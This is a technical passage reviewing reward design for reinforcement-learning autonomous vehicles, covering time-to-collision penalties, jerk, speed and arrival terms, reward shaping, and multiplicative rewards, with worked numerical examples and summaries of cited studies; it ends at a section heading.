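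Later work kept the 1.5-second threshold but dropped these details. FHWA's conflict-counting software uses 1.5 seconds as its default but applies it to the lowest TTC of the whole encounter, according to its user manual, *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* (2008). Since the lowest TTC can't be higher than the TTC when evasion began, the same threshold now counts more events. Later studies took the threshold from the software, as *A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment* (2020) did for a road-hazard warning system.

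Researchers often justify a 1.5-second threshold as the time a driver needs to react. But *A farewell to brake reaction times* (2016) found that drivers typically began to brake less than a second after the situation became urgent, and sooner when it was more urgent, so no single reaction time fits. SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, uses a default of 3 seconds (*SSM Device*, SUMO documentation). *A Co-Simulation Study to Assess the Impacts of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which simulated a hurricane evacuation, used 1.5 seconds for human-driven vehicles and 0.5 for automated ones because automated vehicles react faster. With separate thresholds, replacing human-driven vehicles with automated ones lowers the conflict count even if every vehicle moves exactly as before.

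Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022), in *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts*, object to using the lowest TTC because, by the time an encounter reaches a minimum above zero, the crash has already been avoided. They consider the start of evasion more meaningful because the event can still end with or without a crash at that point. Their objection applies to minimum TTC per episode as an evaluation measure, but it matters less for training, where the penalty applies at each step while the outcome is still open.

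### Four shapes

Designers turn TTC into a penalty in several ways. With a threshold $\tau$ and a weight of 1, the common ones are:

$$r_{\text{fixed}} = -1 \ \text{ if } \text{TTC} < \tau, \qquad r_{\text{linear}} = -\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{TTC}}{\tau}\right)$$

$$r_{\log} = \ln\frac{\text{TTC}}{\tau} \ \text{ if } \text{TTC} < \tau, \qquad r_{\text{inverse}} = -\frac{1}{\text{TTC}} \ \text{ if } \text{TTC} < \tau$$

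All the penalties are zero above the threshold, which is $\tau = 4$ seconds in the table. The last column is the sum of the 39 penalties from the example at the start, in which the car never brakes.

| Shape | TTC 3.9 s | TTC 2.5 s | TTC 1 s | TTC 0.1 s | Total before the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −39 |
| Clipped linear | −0.025 | −0.375 | −0.75 | −0.975 | −19.5 |
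| Logarithmic | −0.025 | −0.47 | −1.39 | −3.69 | −37 |
| Inverse | −0.26 | −0.4 | −1 | −10 | −43 |

At 2.5 seconds the three graded shapes give nearly the same penalty, and differ mainly in the last second before collision. The fixed penalty is the same at 3.9 seconds as at 0.1, so a car already below the threshold gains nothing from slowing down unless its time-to-collision rises back above the threshold. A sharp threshold is also hard to defend on the evidence. Jiao's doctoral dissertation, *Proactive Collision Risk Quantification in Multi-directional Traffic Interactions*, argues that no hard boundary separates conflicts from safe interactions.

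The clipped linear penalty corresponds to a traffic engineering measure called time-integrated TTC. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) describes this measure as how far TTC falls below the threshold, added up over the time TTC stays below it. The undiscounted sum of the linear penalty over an episode equals time-integrated TTC up to a constant factor.

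The logarithmic and inverse penalties have no lower limit, which can add noise to training in a simulator that moves in steps. If a step ends with the cars 1 cm apart and closing at 8 m/s, the TTC is 0.00125 seconds. The logarithmic penalty is then about −8 and the inverse penalty −800, sixteen times the collision penalty of 50 that Yu and colleagues use. If the step had ended with the cars 40 cm apart, the inverse penalty would have been −20. Because this difference depends only on when the step happens to end, an inverse penalty needs a floor on TTC, for instance at 0.1 seconds. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026), a study of learned and human-like vehicles on a simulated highway, applies a TTC penalty below a threshold and subtracts 50 for a collision. With a separate collision penalty, the TTC penalty need not be extreme near contact.

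### Which neighbours count

In car-following there is one TTC. In a merge there may be six, and the designer has to reduce them to one number.

Take a CAV with three neighbours. One is 3 m to the side at the same speed, one is ahead with a TTC of 2 seconds, and one is far off. If the reward uses only the nearest vehicle, it picks the harmless one beside the CAV and the penalty is zero. If it uses the lowest TTC, the clipped linear penalty is −0.5. Averaging the three penalties gives −0.17, so a dangerous approach costs less the more harmless vehicles there are nearby. (Averaging the TTC values themselves is not possible without a cap, since two of them are infinite.)

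The lowest TTC is the safest default of these, but it ignores every neighbour except the worst. A CAV between two vehicles, each at a TTC of 2 seconds, receives the same penalty as a CAV with only one such neighbour. Yu and colleagues instead sum the penalties over pairs, which counts both vehicles, but the sum also grows with traffic density. Under their weights, twelve pairs at a harmless TTC of 10 seconds receive about the same total penalty as one pair at 2.5 seconds, so a policy can improve its return by keeping vehicles out of the intersection. Designers must also decide whether to penalise a CAV for a low TTC to the vehicle behind it. The answer depends partly on who caused it.

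### What a higher threshold does

The time-to-collision threshold $\tau$ limits the closing speed, so it has no effect on two vehicles driving at the same speed, however small the gap. To avoid the penalty at a gap $d$, the rear vehicle must close at no more than $d/\tau$. At 20 m, that limit is 13.3 m/s with a threshold of 1.5 seconds, 5 m/s with 4 seconds and 2.9 m/s with 7 seconds.

The effect on following distance therefore depends on how much speeds vary. If the car ahead regularly slows by 1 m/s before the follower responds, a 4-second threshold requires a gap of only 4 m. In stop-and-go traffic with speed differences of 5 m/s, it requires 20 m.

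Stopping behind a stationary car shows how strict a threshold can become. Suppose a vehicle brakes at a constant rate $a$ and comes to rest a distance $d_0$ behind the car. At speed $v$ the remaining gap is $v^2/(2a) + d_0$, so

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{v}{2a} + \frac{d_0}{v}, \qquad \text{with a minimum of} \quad \sqrt{\frac{2 d_0}{a}}$$

A vehicle that brakes gently at 2 m/s² and stops 2 m behind a stationary car reaches a minimum TTC of 1.4 seconds, so an ordinary stop at a traffic light counts as a conflict by the 1.5-second standard. To avoid any penalty at the same deceleration $a$, the vehicle has to stop at least $a\tau^2/2$ behind the car ahead, which is 2.25 m for a threshold $\tau$ of 1.5 seconds and 16 m for 4 seconds. It could also brake more gently and approach the queue slowly, which takes longer. A trained policy will do neither completely, and will accept some penalty in exchange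 for progress, depending on the reward weights.

### A reward for car-following

*Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) combines TTC, headway and jerk in a reward for following another car. (Meixin Zhu is not the first author of the Qwen-Drive study.) Later work, including *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, uses the same measures.

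The training data came from the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) project, which recorded every vehicle on about 500 m of Interstate 80 near San Francisco in 2005. From 45 minutes of afternoon traffic, the researchers extracted 1,341 episodes in which one car followed another in the same lane for more than 15 seconds, and they trained on 70% of them. In each episode, the simulator replayed the leader's recorded motion while the policy chose the follower's acceleration, between −3 and 3 m/s², every tenth of a second. The policy's inputs were the follower's speed, the gap between the two cars and the difference in their speeds.

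The reward at each step is

$$r = \ln\frac{\text{TTC}}{7}\bigg|_{\text{TTC} \le 7} + f(h) - \frac{j^2}{3600}$$

where $h$ is the time headway, $j$ the jerk, and the first term is zero when TTC exceeds 7 seconds or the gap is not closing. All three weights are 1. Because published thresholds ranged from 1.5 to 5 seconds, the researchers derived their own from the recordings. Ten per cent of the recorded TTC values were below 7 seconds. The headway term $f$ is the bell-shaped curve, skewed to the right, that best fitted the headways of the recorded drivers. It peaks at about 0.65 for a headway of 1.3 seconds and falls towards zero for headways that are much shorter or longer.

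The car at 12 m/s that is 20 m behind a car at 4 m/s has a TTC of 2.5 seconds, so its TTC term is $\ln(2.5/7) = -1.03$. Its headway of 1.67 seconds adds 0.54, which is close to the maximum. The total is −0.49, so the approach is penalized despite the good headway. At the best headway, the two terms cancel at a TTC of about 3.6 seconds. The jerk term has little effect here, since a firm onset of braking at 6 m/s³ subtracts 0.01.

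The reward has no separate collision penalty because the logarithm falls without limit as TTC approaches zero. As written, however, the formula gives zero once the gap becomes negative, when the follower overlaps the car ahead, so a simulator using this reward would need to end the episode at contact.

The trained policy earned about 0.64 per step, almost the maximum of the headway term alone. In steady following, the TTC and jerk terms were close to zero and the policy simply held the headway that paid best. Compared with the recorded drivers on the same episodes, it did better on every measure:

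| Measure | Recorded drivers | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a minimum TTC below 5 s | about 35% | about 8% |
| Range of time headway | 0 to 6 s | 1 to 2 s |
| Range of jerk | −10 to 10 m/s³ | −5 to 5 m/s³ |

The comparison uses the same three quantities as the reward, so it is weak evidence that the policy is safer. Using real lead vehicles is a strength, but they came from one stretch of motorway at rush hour, and the selection rule excluded every episode in which another car cut in.

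The headway target is based on how drivers on Interstate 80 drove, which isn't necessarily how they should have driven. Meixin Zhu and colleagues note that American driver training recommends a headway of at least 2 seconds and that Germany fines drivers below 0.9 seconds. Their reward gives 0.49 for a headway of 0.9 seconds, the German threshold, and only 0.38 for the 2 seconds recommended in American training.

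### Tailgating at equal speed

Two cars drive at 30 m/s with 5 m between them. Their TTC is infinite, so a TTC penalty of any shape is zero. The leader then brakes at 6 m/s², and the follower does the same half a second later. In that half second, the gap shrinks to 4.25 m and the follower becomes 3 m/s faster. The speed difference stays at 3 m/s, and the cars collide about 1.9 seconds after the leader first braked.

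The first penalty comes 0.2 seconds after the leader starts to brake with a 4-second threshold, and almost half a second after with a 1.5-second threshold. By the time the follower reacts, it must brake harder than the leader, at about 7.1 m/s² or more, to avoid the collision. TTC does not account for whether the vehicle can brake that hard, but other safety rewards do.

Training could still discourage tailgating indirectly. If lead vehicles often brake hard, short gaps often lead to penalties, and the critic learns to value them less. This rarely happens in a simulator where human-driven vehicles brake smoothly and predictably. There, a short gap only benefits the agent, because it takes up less road and keeps other vehicles from cutting in.

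The usual way to penalize tailgating that TTC misses is to add a headway term. A car following 5 m behind another at 30 m/s has a headway of 0.17 seconds. The headway reward used by Meixin Zhu and colleagues is almost zero there and 0.65 at the best headway, so the follower loses about 0.65 at every step until it drops back. Neither measure can replace the other, because a car closing at 8 m/s with a headway of 1.67 seconds has a good headway but a bad TTC, while the tailgater has a good TTC but a bad headway. Abouelazm and colleagues cite research favoring TTC if only one measure is available, since a low TTC nearly always calls for immediate action and a short headway often does not.

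### Crossing paths and changing speeds

The car-following formula for TTC works only when both cars travel along the same line. Suppose car A approaches an intersection from the west and car B from the south, both at 10 m/s. Each car is 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, and A's centre is 20 m from the crossing point while B's is 24 m from it. The formula does not apply here because neither car follows the other.

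Two-dimensional TTC moves both rectangles forward at constant velocity and finds the first moment when they overlap. Here they first overlap after 2.1 seconds. If B starts 28 m away instead, A clears the shared area after 2.3 seconds and B enters it after 2.5. The rectangles never touch, so two-dimensional TTC is infinite, even though the cars miss each other by less than 0.2 seconds.

Post-encroachment time (PET) covers this case by measuring the time between one road user leaving the shared area and the other arriving, which is 0.17 seconds here. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* describes such a measure as suitable for crossing conflicts and less valid for car-following. Its drawback as a training signal is that it can't be calculated until the second car has arrived. Jiao and colleagues mention a predicted version that extrapolates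 both cars' movements, which could supply a penalty at every step before the crossing.

The formula that Yu and colleagues use, distance over relative speed, also covers crossing paths, though crudely. If relative speed is the magnitude of the velocity difference, the formula gives a TTC of 2.2 seconds for the colliding pair and 2.4 seconds for the pair that just misses, which is a useful signal in both cases. But if B is 60 m away and will arrive more than three seconds after A has gone, the formula still gives 4.5 seconds, and the policy receives a penalty of about 0.45 for a safe crossing.

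TTC can also miss dangerous merges. In one near-crash in the test by Jiao and colleagues, a car merged in front of another and forced it to brake, but the TTC never fell below 10.59 seconds. The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) did flag the event. Conversely, Jiao and colleagues point out that a TTC of 3 seconds may be dangerous on a highway but not during a cooperative lane change or while slowing for an urban intersection. CAVs use their data links to arrange close manoeuvres that would be risky without communication, so a single threshold for all situations penalises safe cooperative manoeuvres as well as dangerous ones.

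TTC also assumes that nobody changes speed. If two cars are driving at 15 m/s, 15 m apart, when the leader begins to brake at 4 m/s², the TTC at that moment is infinite because their speeds are still equal. Yet the follower would hit the leader in 2.7 seconds if it kept its speed. Johnsson and Laureshyn cite evidence that adding acceleration to the formula tends to make the predictions less realistic, presumably because few drivers hold the same acceleration for long. They favour predicting each road user's path from recordings of others who made the same manoeuvre undisturbed. That prediction holds only until someone starts to evade. They argue that TTC values after that point rest on unrealistic assumptions and should not be trusted, but the minimum TTC usually occurs in this phase.

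### Does the penalty change the goal?

Many designers add a TTC penalty to help the policy learn, not because low TTC is bad in itself. This is called reward shaping, and it may change which policy is best.

Ng, Harada and Russell answered this in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$

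$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The best policies then stay the same. If the potential is set to zero when the episode ends, the discounted extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $\Phi(s_0)$ is the potential at the start, because every later potential is added once and subtracted once. No later action can change this sum. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any extra reward that depends on states and actions but does not have this form changes the best policy in some environments.

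A threshold penalty does not have this form, because its total depends on the route. From the same starting state, a cautious vehicle incurs no penalty, while a bolder one is penalized at every step below the threshold. Suppose a CAV behind a slow truck receives a reward of 1 for arriving, with a discount factor of 0.99. If it waits, it arrives after 100 steps, and the discounted reward is 0.37. If it overtakes, it arrives after 70 steps, and the discounted reward is 0.49, but it spends the first five steps below the threshold. Neither choice leads to a crash, so overtaking is better without the TTC penalty. With a fixed penalty of 0.05 per step below the threshold, overtaking adds about 0.25 in penalties and only 0.13 in reward, so waiting is better.

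A designer who only wants faster learning can use the clipped linear penalty as a potential. When TTC falls from 3 to 2.5 seconds, the vehicle loses about 0.12, and when it rises again the vehicle gets about 0.13 back. A vehicle that crashes from a TTC of 0.1 seconds receives 0.975 at the moment of impact, because the potential rises from −0.975 to zero when the episode ends. This cancels the TTC penalties it collected on the way, so only the collision penalty distinguishes the crash from a safe trip. The policy may learn to avoid crashes sooner, but the best policy still has no reason to leave more room than it needs to avoid contact. The theorem covers only the best policy, and training usually stops short of that, so even a potential can affect how the trained vehicle drives.

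A designer who wants more room, as most presumably do in traffic with human drivers, needs a penalty that changes the best policy. The TTC term then helps define good driving, and its weight determines how heavily near misses count. In the truck example, the best choice changes at a penalty of about 0.026 per step. At 0.05, spending half a second below the threshold counts as worse than arriving three seconds late.

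## Jerk, speed and arrival: weighing safety against getting there

The truck example involved a trade-off between a TTC penalty and the reward for arriving. When the total reward also includes jerk and speed terms, a CAV's behavior in a merge depends on how much gain in one term makes up for a loss in another.

### The jerk penalty

Jerk is the change in acceleration divided by the time step, so the same command can produce very different values at different step lengths. If a car goes from constant speed to braking at 4 m/s² within one step, its jerk is −40 m/s³ with a step of 0.1 seconds, −80 m/s³ with 0.05 seconds and −8 m/s³ with 0.5 seconds.

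Designers usually square the jerk so that one sharp change is penalized more than several gentle ones. If a car builds up 4 m/s² of braking evenly over $n$ steps of 0.1 seconds, the squared jerks add up to $1600/n$, or 1,600 for one step and 320 for five. The same half-second build-up adds up to 640 in a simulator with 0.05-second steps.

Published rewards scale the jerk term very differently. Meixin Zhu and colleagues divide squared jerk by 3,600, the square of 60 m/s³, which is the largest jerk their acceleration limits allow in one step. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* also scales by the largest possible jerk, so the term stays between 0 and 1. *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) divides jerk by 2 m/s³ before squaring, on the grounds that higher jerk tends to feel uncomfortable. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework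 for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) has a comfort mode that subtracts squared jerk without scaling it, alongside TTC and headway terms with weights of 2 and 1.5.

| Scaling before any weight | Penalty for one step at 40 m/s³ |
|---|---|
| Largest possible jerk (60 m/s³) | 0.44 |
| Comfortable jerk (2 m/s³) | 400 |
| None, with jerk in m/s³ | 1,600 |

A weight can make up for the scaling, but copying a weight from another reward without its scaling can introduce an error of a factor of thousands. A reward can also penalise only jerk above a threshold, such as NAVSIM's 4.13 m/s³. Ordinary driving then incurs no penalty, and the reward gives no incentive to reduce jerk that is already below the threshold.

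### Emergency braking

The jerk penalty applies to an emergency stop as much as to careless driving. A car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at up to 8 m/s² stops in 14 m if it brakes fully at once. If it keeps its jerk within 4.13 m/s³, it needs almost two seconds to reach full braking and stops in 27 m.

A jerk penalty can make a crash score better than a hard stop. Full braking within one step is a jerk of 80 m/s³, which loses 6,400 points under the unscaled penalty. Yu and colleagues subtract 50 for a collision. If one reward used both values, hitting the obstacle would score better than braking hard, and the car would have to build up its braking over nearly 13 seconds for the stop to score better than the crash. Under the scaling that Meixin Zhu and colleagues use, the same hard stop loses 1.8 points, which would hardly affect the decision. *How to Brake?* (2025), a study of emergency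 braking by reinforcement learning, balances a jerk term with a collision penalty that grows with the relative speed at impact, so braking improves the score even when the car can no longer avoid the crash.

*Comfort by Construction* measured how smoother driving affects safety when it is enforced by hard limits instead of a penalty. The researchers trained policies on recorded Waymo scenes with a reward for reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road, and changed only which accelerations and steering rates the vehicles could choose. With no comfort limits, 0.48% of vehicles collided and 98.7% reached their goals, but they exceeded the range of even aggressive human driving on more than a quarter of their steps, often by braking and steering sharply at the last moment. Limits at the edge of aggressive human driving raised collisions to 1.65% and lowered arrivals to 96.9%. With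 limits set to normal comfort, 2.27% of vehicles collided and 92.7% arrived.

The researchers conclude that the unlimited policy had a low collision rate because the simulator was permissive. That is probably right for the most extreme manoeuvres, since the worst jerk exceeded the aggressive limit by a factor of about 46. But their limits are based on what human drivers do and passengers accept, and a car can brake harder than that. A real car might have avoided some of the extra collisions under the limits with a very uncomfortable stop.

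They also object to jerk penalties in general, because the best policy will still exceed the comfort range whenever an evasive manoeuvre is worth more than the penalty. But a passenger would want that in an emergency. A hard limit has to be loose enough to allow emergency manoeuvres, and a penalty can then smooth the driving within it.

### Speed, progress and arrival

A speed reward encourages the car to go fast at each step. In the 2021 car-following model, the reward is the current speed divided by the desired speed, and it drops to zero once the car exceeds the desired speed. With a desired speed of 13.9 m/s, a car receives 1 at exactly that speed and 0 at 14 m/s. The comfort mode of the passenger-directed system gives up to 1.5 at the speed limit, subtracts a penalty above it, and gives speed less weight than the fast mode does.

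A progress reward, unlike a speed reward, gives nothing for circling or driving the wrong way. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* combines speed, progress and arrival rewards.

Rewards for speed or progress do not necessarily encourage a car to hurry. Speed added up over time is distance, so on a route of fixed length a slow trip earns the same undiscounted total as a fast one. Hurrying increases the total only if the reward is discounted, each step carries a penalty, or a time limit ends the episode before a slow car finishes the route.

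Discounting affects the arrival reward even more. One of the cooperative driving studies described below gives 30 points for arrival, with a discount factor of 0.98 and ten steps per second. At that rate, an arrival 18 seconds away, the length of an episode, is worth 0.8 points. A larger arrival reward is mostly meant to raise the success rate, which doesn't necessarily change with the crash rate, as in the merging study *CARGO*.

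### Telling one action from another

Suppose a CAV is driving at 10 m/s and its reward is its speed divided by a maximum of 25 m/s. If it accelerates at 1 m/s² for 0.1 seconds instead of holding its speed, it travels 5 mm further and reaches 10.1 m/s, which gives a reward of 0.404 instead of 0.400. Keeping the extra speed for good would add 0.2 to a return of 20 (with a discount factor of 0.98). The critic has to detect that 1% difference while other vehicles speed up, slow down and change lanes at random.

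Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Differentiated Reward Method for Reinforcement Learning based Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Algorithms*, proposed paying for change instead of for the present state. They give every position on the road a value that rises toward the end of the road and toward the lane the vehicle needs for its turn:

$$f(x, y) = \frac{e^{-(l-x)^2 / 2\sigma^2}}{\zeta\,|y_{\text{target}} - y| + 1}$$

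Here $l - x$ is the remaining distance and $y$ is the lane number. The constants $\sigma$ and $\zeta$ set how fast the value falls with distance and with lanes. The reward at each step is the rate at which the vehicle's own movement raises this value. A second term adds 1 point whenever the vehicle accelerates or holds a high speed.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) develop the idea further in *Hybrid Differential Reward*, with $\sigma = 60$ m and $\zeta = 1$. With those constants, a CAV travelling at 12 m/s, 60 m from the end and one lane away from its target, earns about 0.06 for staying in its lane, 0.21 for changing toward the target and −0.09 for changing away. A reward based on position alone would barely separate these choices before the lane change was complete. However, accelerating changes the 0.06 by less than 1%, so the second term is still needed. The first term also has little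 effect at the start of their 250 m road, where $f$ is below 0.0002.

The first term is close to the potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell, which leaves the best policy unchanged, though it matches only approximately because the implementation drops the discount factor. The second term changes the goal. A car that alternates between braking and accelerating earns the point on half its steps, while a car that holds a steady 15 m/s never earns it.

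The tests of the February 2025 version compared three rewards on a straight four-lane road. The first was a common weighted sum of speed, reaching the right lane, collisions and lane changes. The second subtracted the average from this sum, a method called reward centring that removes the large constant part of the return. The third was the new reward. The table gives the results for the QMIX algorithm, which combines the vehicles' separate value estimates into one for the team.

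| Penetration rate | Common reward | Centred reward | Differentiated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 49% success, 8.0 m/s | 61%, 11.0 m/s | 96%, 11.5 m/s |
| 50% | 34%, 7.2 m/s | 69%, 14.2 m/s | 97%, 12.1 m/s |
| 75% | 42%, 6.3 m/s | 74%, 10.6 m/s | 95%, 12.0 m/s |
| 100% | 34%, 11.9 m/s | 63%, 12.6 m/s | 89%, 16.8 m/s |

Success here means that a CAV reached its target. The average minimum gap per episode was 32 to 54 m with the new reward and below 7 m with the other two. The new reward was not always faster (see the 50% row). With MADQN, in which each vehicle learns alone, the centred reward was also faster at penetration rates of 25% and 50%. At 100%, it had the higher success rate, 46% against 40%.

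The evidence on safety is weaker than these gaps suggest. Traffic was light, with one vehicle per lane every 14 seconds, and the results include no collision rates. The weights also penalize crashes lightly. A crash between two cars subtracts 10 points, 5 for each vehicle, which is as much as the CAVs together earn when all of them accelerate for a single step of 0.1 seconds.

The November 2025 version adds a TTC penalty with a threshold of 3 seconds, and this time Han and colleagues counted collisions. With QMIX, only the new reward quickly brought collisions close to zero. With MAPPO, which trains an actor and a central critic, the CAVs learned a useful cooperative policy only under the new reward. The worst collision rate, 0.145 per hour, came from centring the new reward, perhaps because subtracting the average removes part of the signal that the new terms supply. Both studies used the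 same kind of road, without merges or crossing traffic, where the target lane never changes. In a ramp merge, the right position depends on what the other drivers do, and a fixed value for each point on the road could not reflect that.

### One merge as a weighted sum

A CAV on a ramp can cut in now or wait five seconds for a larger gap. Suppose that full speed earns $w_v$ per second and that the episode has a fixed length, so waiting costs $5w_v$. Cutting in means two seconds at a TTC of 1.5 seconds. The clipped linear penalty with a threshold of 4 seconds is $1 - 1.5/4 = 0.625$ per second, and with a weight $w_T$ this comes to $1.25\,w_T$. Cutting in scores higher when

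$$5\,w_v > 1.25\,w_T, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad w_T < 4\,w_v$$

In this merge, the best policy always cuts in when the TTC weight is 3.9 times the speed weight and always waits when it is 4.1 times. If the same manoeuvre kept a TTC of 2.5 seconds, the best policy would switch from cutting in to waiting at a ratio of 6.7. Raising the TTC weight therefore removes the tightest merges first.

Now suppose that cutting in ends in a crash with probability $p$, and that a crash costs $C$, counting both the collision penalty and the rewards the vehicle loses. Cutting in then scores higher when

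$$5\,w_v > 1.25\,w_T + p\,C$$

If $C$ is 50 times the speed weight, a crash risk of 0.1% lowers the tipping point only from 4 to 3.96, while a risk of 2% lowers it to 3.2. The table gives the highest crash risk at which cutting in still earns the higher reward.

| TTC weight (speed weight 1) | Crash costs 50 | Crash costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 0.38% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.25% |
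| 3 | 2.5% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

With a TTC weight of 2 and a collision penalty of 50, the best policy accepts one crash in 20 merges to save five seconds. At the risk levels that matter on a road, the collision penalty has little effect, and the TTC weight almost entirely determines the policy's behavior. This is useful for training, but it means that a weight chosen for near misses also determines how often the CAV gives way.

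Discounting and an arrival reward also shift the point at which waiting becomes the better choice. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, the five seconds of waiting count as 3.95 and the two seconds of low TTC as 1.82, so waiting becomes better at a ratio of 3.5. If the CAV also receives an arrival reward of 30, which it collects after 10 seconds if it cuts in and after 15 if it waits, the delay reduces the return from waiting by a further 4.3 points. The TTC weight must then exceed 7.3 for waiting to be better. Adding an arrival reward without raising the TTC weight therefore makes the policy more aggressive.

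### Training with some of the terms

The direct way to find out what a reward term does is to train without it. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) did this for ZTRS, a planner that drives a single car. ZTRS uses camera images to pick one of 16,384 stored four-second paths. Its training reward is a rule-based score, which the researchers split into safety terms (collisions, TTC, staying on the road and in lane, direction and traffic lights), a progress term and comfort terms. They tested the planners on recorded scenes from NAVSIM, where the best possible score is 100.

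| Terms in the reward | No collision at fault | TTC | Progress | Consistency of successive plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 98.6 | 96.3 | 63.3 | 24.5 | 72.0 |
| Safety and progress | 98.4 | 97.8 | 83.8 | 49.8 | 82.4 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 97.8 | 97.0 | 84.1 | 77.2 | 85.3 |

The planner trained on safety alone avoided collisions best but made little progress. A safety-only reward gives a slow path and a faster path the same score if both are safe, so it doesn't push the planner toward the faster one. Adding a reward for progress worsened the collision score by only 0.2 points and improved the TTC score.

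Adding comfort to the reward lowered the collision score by another 0.6 points, more than the earlier addition did, while the total rose by 2.9. The lower collision score fits the conflict between smoothness and evasive action. Across the table, the shortfall from a perfect collision score grew from 1.4 to 2.2 points, an increase of more than half. These differences are small, and a second training run of the full system changed its total by 0.2 points, so chance may account for some of them. The total also includes the terms that the researchers added, so it was bound to favour the full reward.

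On a harder set of scenes, one version of ZTRS scored 98.4 on avoiding collisions and 62.8 on progress, while a planner trained to imitate human drivers scored 97.3 and 83.4. In synthetic follow-up scenes, ZTRS had a much larger lead on avoiding collisions, 91.8 to 79.4, but again made far less progress. The other cars in these tests did not have to cooperate with it, so the results are weak evidence of how it would merge among human drivers.

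Fairness also matters in city-scale mixed traffic, because a policy can keep most vehicles moving by making a side road wait. Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, simulated 18 intersections in Colorado Springs without traffic lights. Each CAV within 30 m of an intersection chooses to stop or go, and the HDVs behind it have to follow. The reward adds the normalised waiting time of the CAV's queue if it goes and subtracts it if it stops. It also subtracts 0.2 times the variance of the queue lengths and, if the CAV goes while vehicles on crossing paths are about to enter, 0.5 times a threat score from 0 to 1. A fixed safety rule overrides dangerous decisions to go, with a penalty of 1 point.

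Ignoring later rewards, going scores higher than stopping when $w - 0.5T > -w$, or $w > T/4$, where $w$ is the waiting time and $T$ is the threat score. At the highest threat, going is the better-scoring choice for a CAV once its queue's normalised waiting time passes 0.25. This threshold rises to 0.75 if the CAV expects the safety rule to step in. A long enough wait can therefore outweigh any threat, so the fixed safety rule has to stop the unsafe moves that the reward still favours.

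With 90% CAVs, the rule overrode 2.9% of decisions to go, compared with 20.6% for an earlier learned policy by Wang and colleagues. The longest period with average waits above a minute on one approach fell from 375 to 140 seconds. At 40% CAVs, the override rate, which measures interventions rather than crashes, hardly differed between the two policies (15.7% against 16.5%).

Islam and Li then added a routing system that sends CAVs to intersections with too few of them. At a penetration rate of 40%, routing raised throughput per intersection by 9%, but overrides rose to 20.0%, above the earlier policy's rate, and the average wait lengthened from 5.69 to 5.85 seconds. At 50%, routing raised overrides from 20.7% to 23.6%. From 70% upward, it mostly helped. The new policy without routing also used up to 1% more fuel than the earlier policy at five of the six penetration rates.

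The researchers attribute the gains in fairness to the queue term, but they did not train without it. The term is also weak. If the normalised queue lengths lie between 0 and 1, their variance cannot exceed 0.25, so the penalty is at most 0.05 per step. The first term gives a larger reward for clearing a queue that has waited longer, and may account for much of the improvement.

### Multiplying the terms

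In a weighted sum, enough speed makes up for any amount of risk, so some designers multiply terms instead. The NAVSIM score, which Li and colleagues use as a reward, multiplies a weighted average of TTC, progress, lane keeping and comfort by factors for collisions, leaving the road, driving direction and traffic lights. Progress can therefore offset a low TTC, but not a collision that sets the whole product to zero.

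Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, multiply more of the terms. They train a planner on a fixed set of recorded driving, without a simulator, in segments of 3.2 seconds. At each step

$$r = p \prod_k f_k - c_{\text{area}} - c_{\text{TTC}}$$

where $p$ is progress along the route relative to the speed limit. The factors $f_k$ cover the drivable area, lane position, direction, speed, TTC and comfort, and each lies between 0.1 and 1 (comfort never falls below 0.5). The subtracted terms apply only close to the edge of the road and at a TTC below 0.95 seconds. A segment with a collision returns −5 in total, and no later rewards count.

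Because the factors stay positive, bad driving shrinks the reward for progress but never makes it negative. This removes one cause of the parked car, since moving forward badly still gets more reward than standing still. In the merge above, cutting in at a TTC of 1.5 seconds has a factor of about 0.46, if the factor rises in a straight line over the range that Selim and colleagues give, from 0.5 to 3 seconds. Two seconds of cutting in then lose about 1.1 seconds' worth of progress, while waiting loses five. Even a factor of zero would lose only two seconds' worth. No TTC factor can therefore make the CAV wait, because it cannot take away more than the progress made during the risky seconds.

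The remaining deterrent is the collision return, and it is mild. If we assume the CAV makes full progress from then on unless it crashes, then with their discount factor of 0.99, cutting in has a higher expected return than waiting up to a crash risk of about 30%. The actual planner should be far more careful, because its training also penalises departures from the recorded human driving. A product has another blind spot at standstill, because zero progress makes it zero whatever the other factors are. A car stopped in the path of a truck therefore gets a safety signal only from the subtracted terms.

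Selim and colleagues compared their reward with plain imitation, but not with an additive reward. Without their additional constraint on interactions, the reward raised the average score from 68.2 to 70.1 on the hard test scenes of nuPlan with reactive traffic. On the validation scenes with replayed traffic, the score went from 89.8 to 89.4, well within the variation between checkpoints. Adding the constraint raised the two scores to 72.9 and 91.3. They also used the policy to drive a full-size truck on a snowy test track, but report only example manoeuvres from that test.

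### The Pareto front

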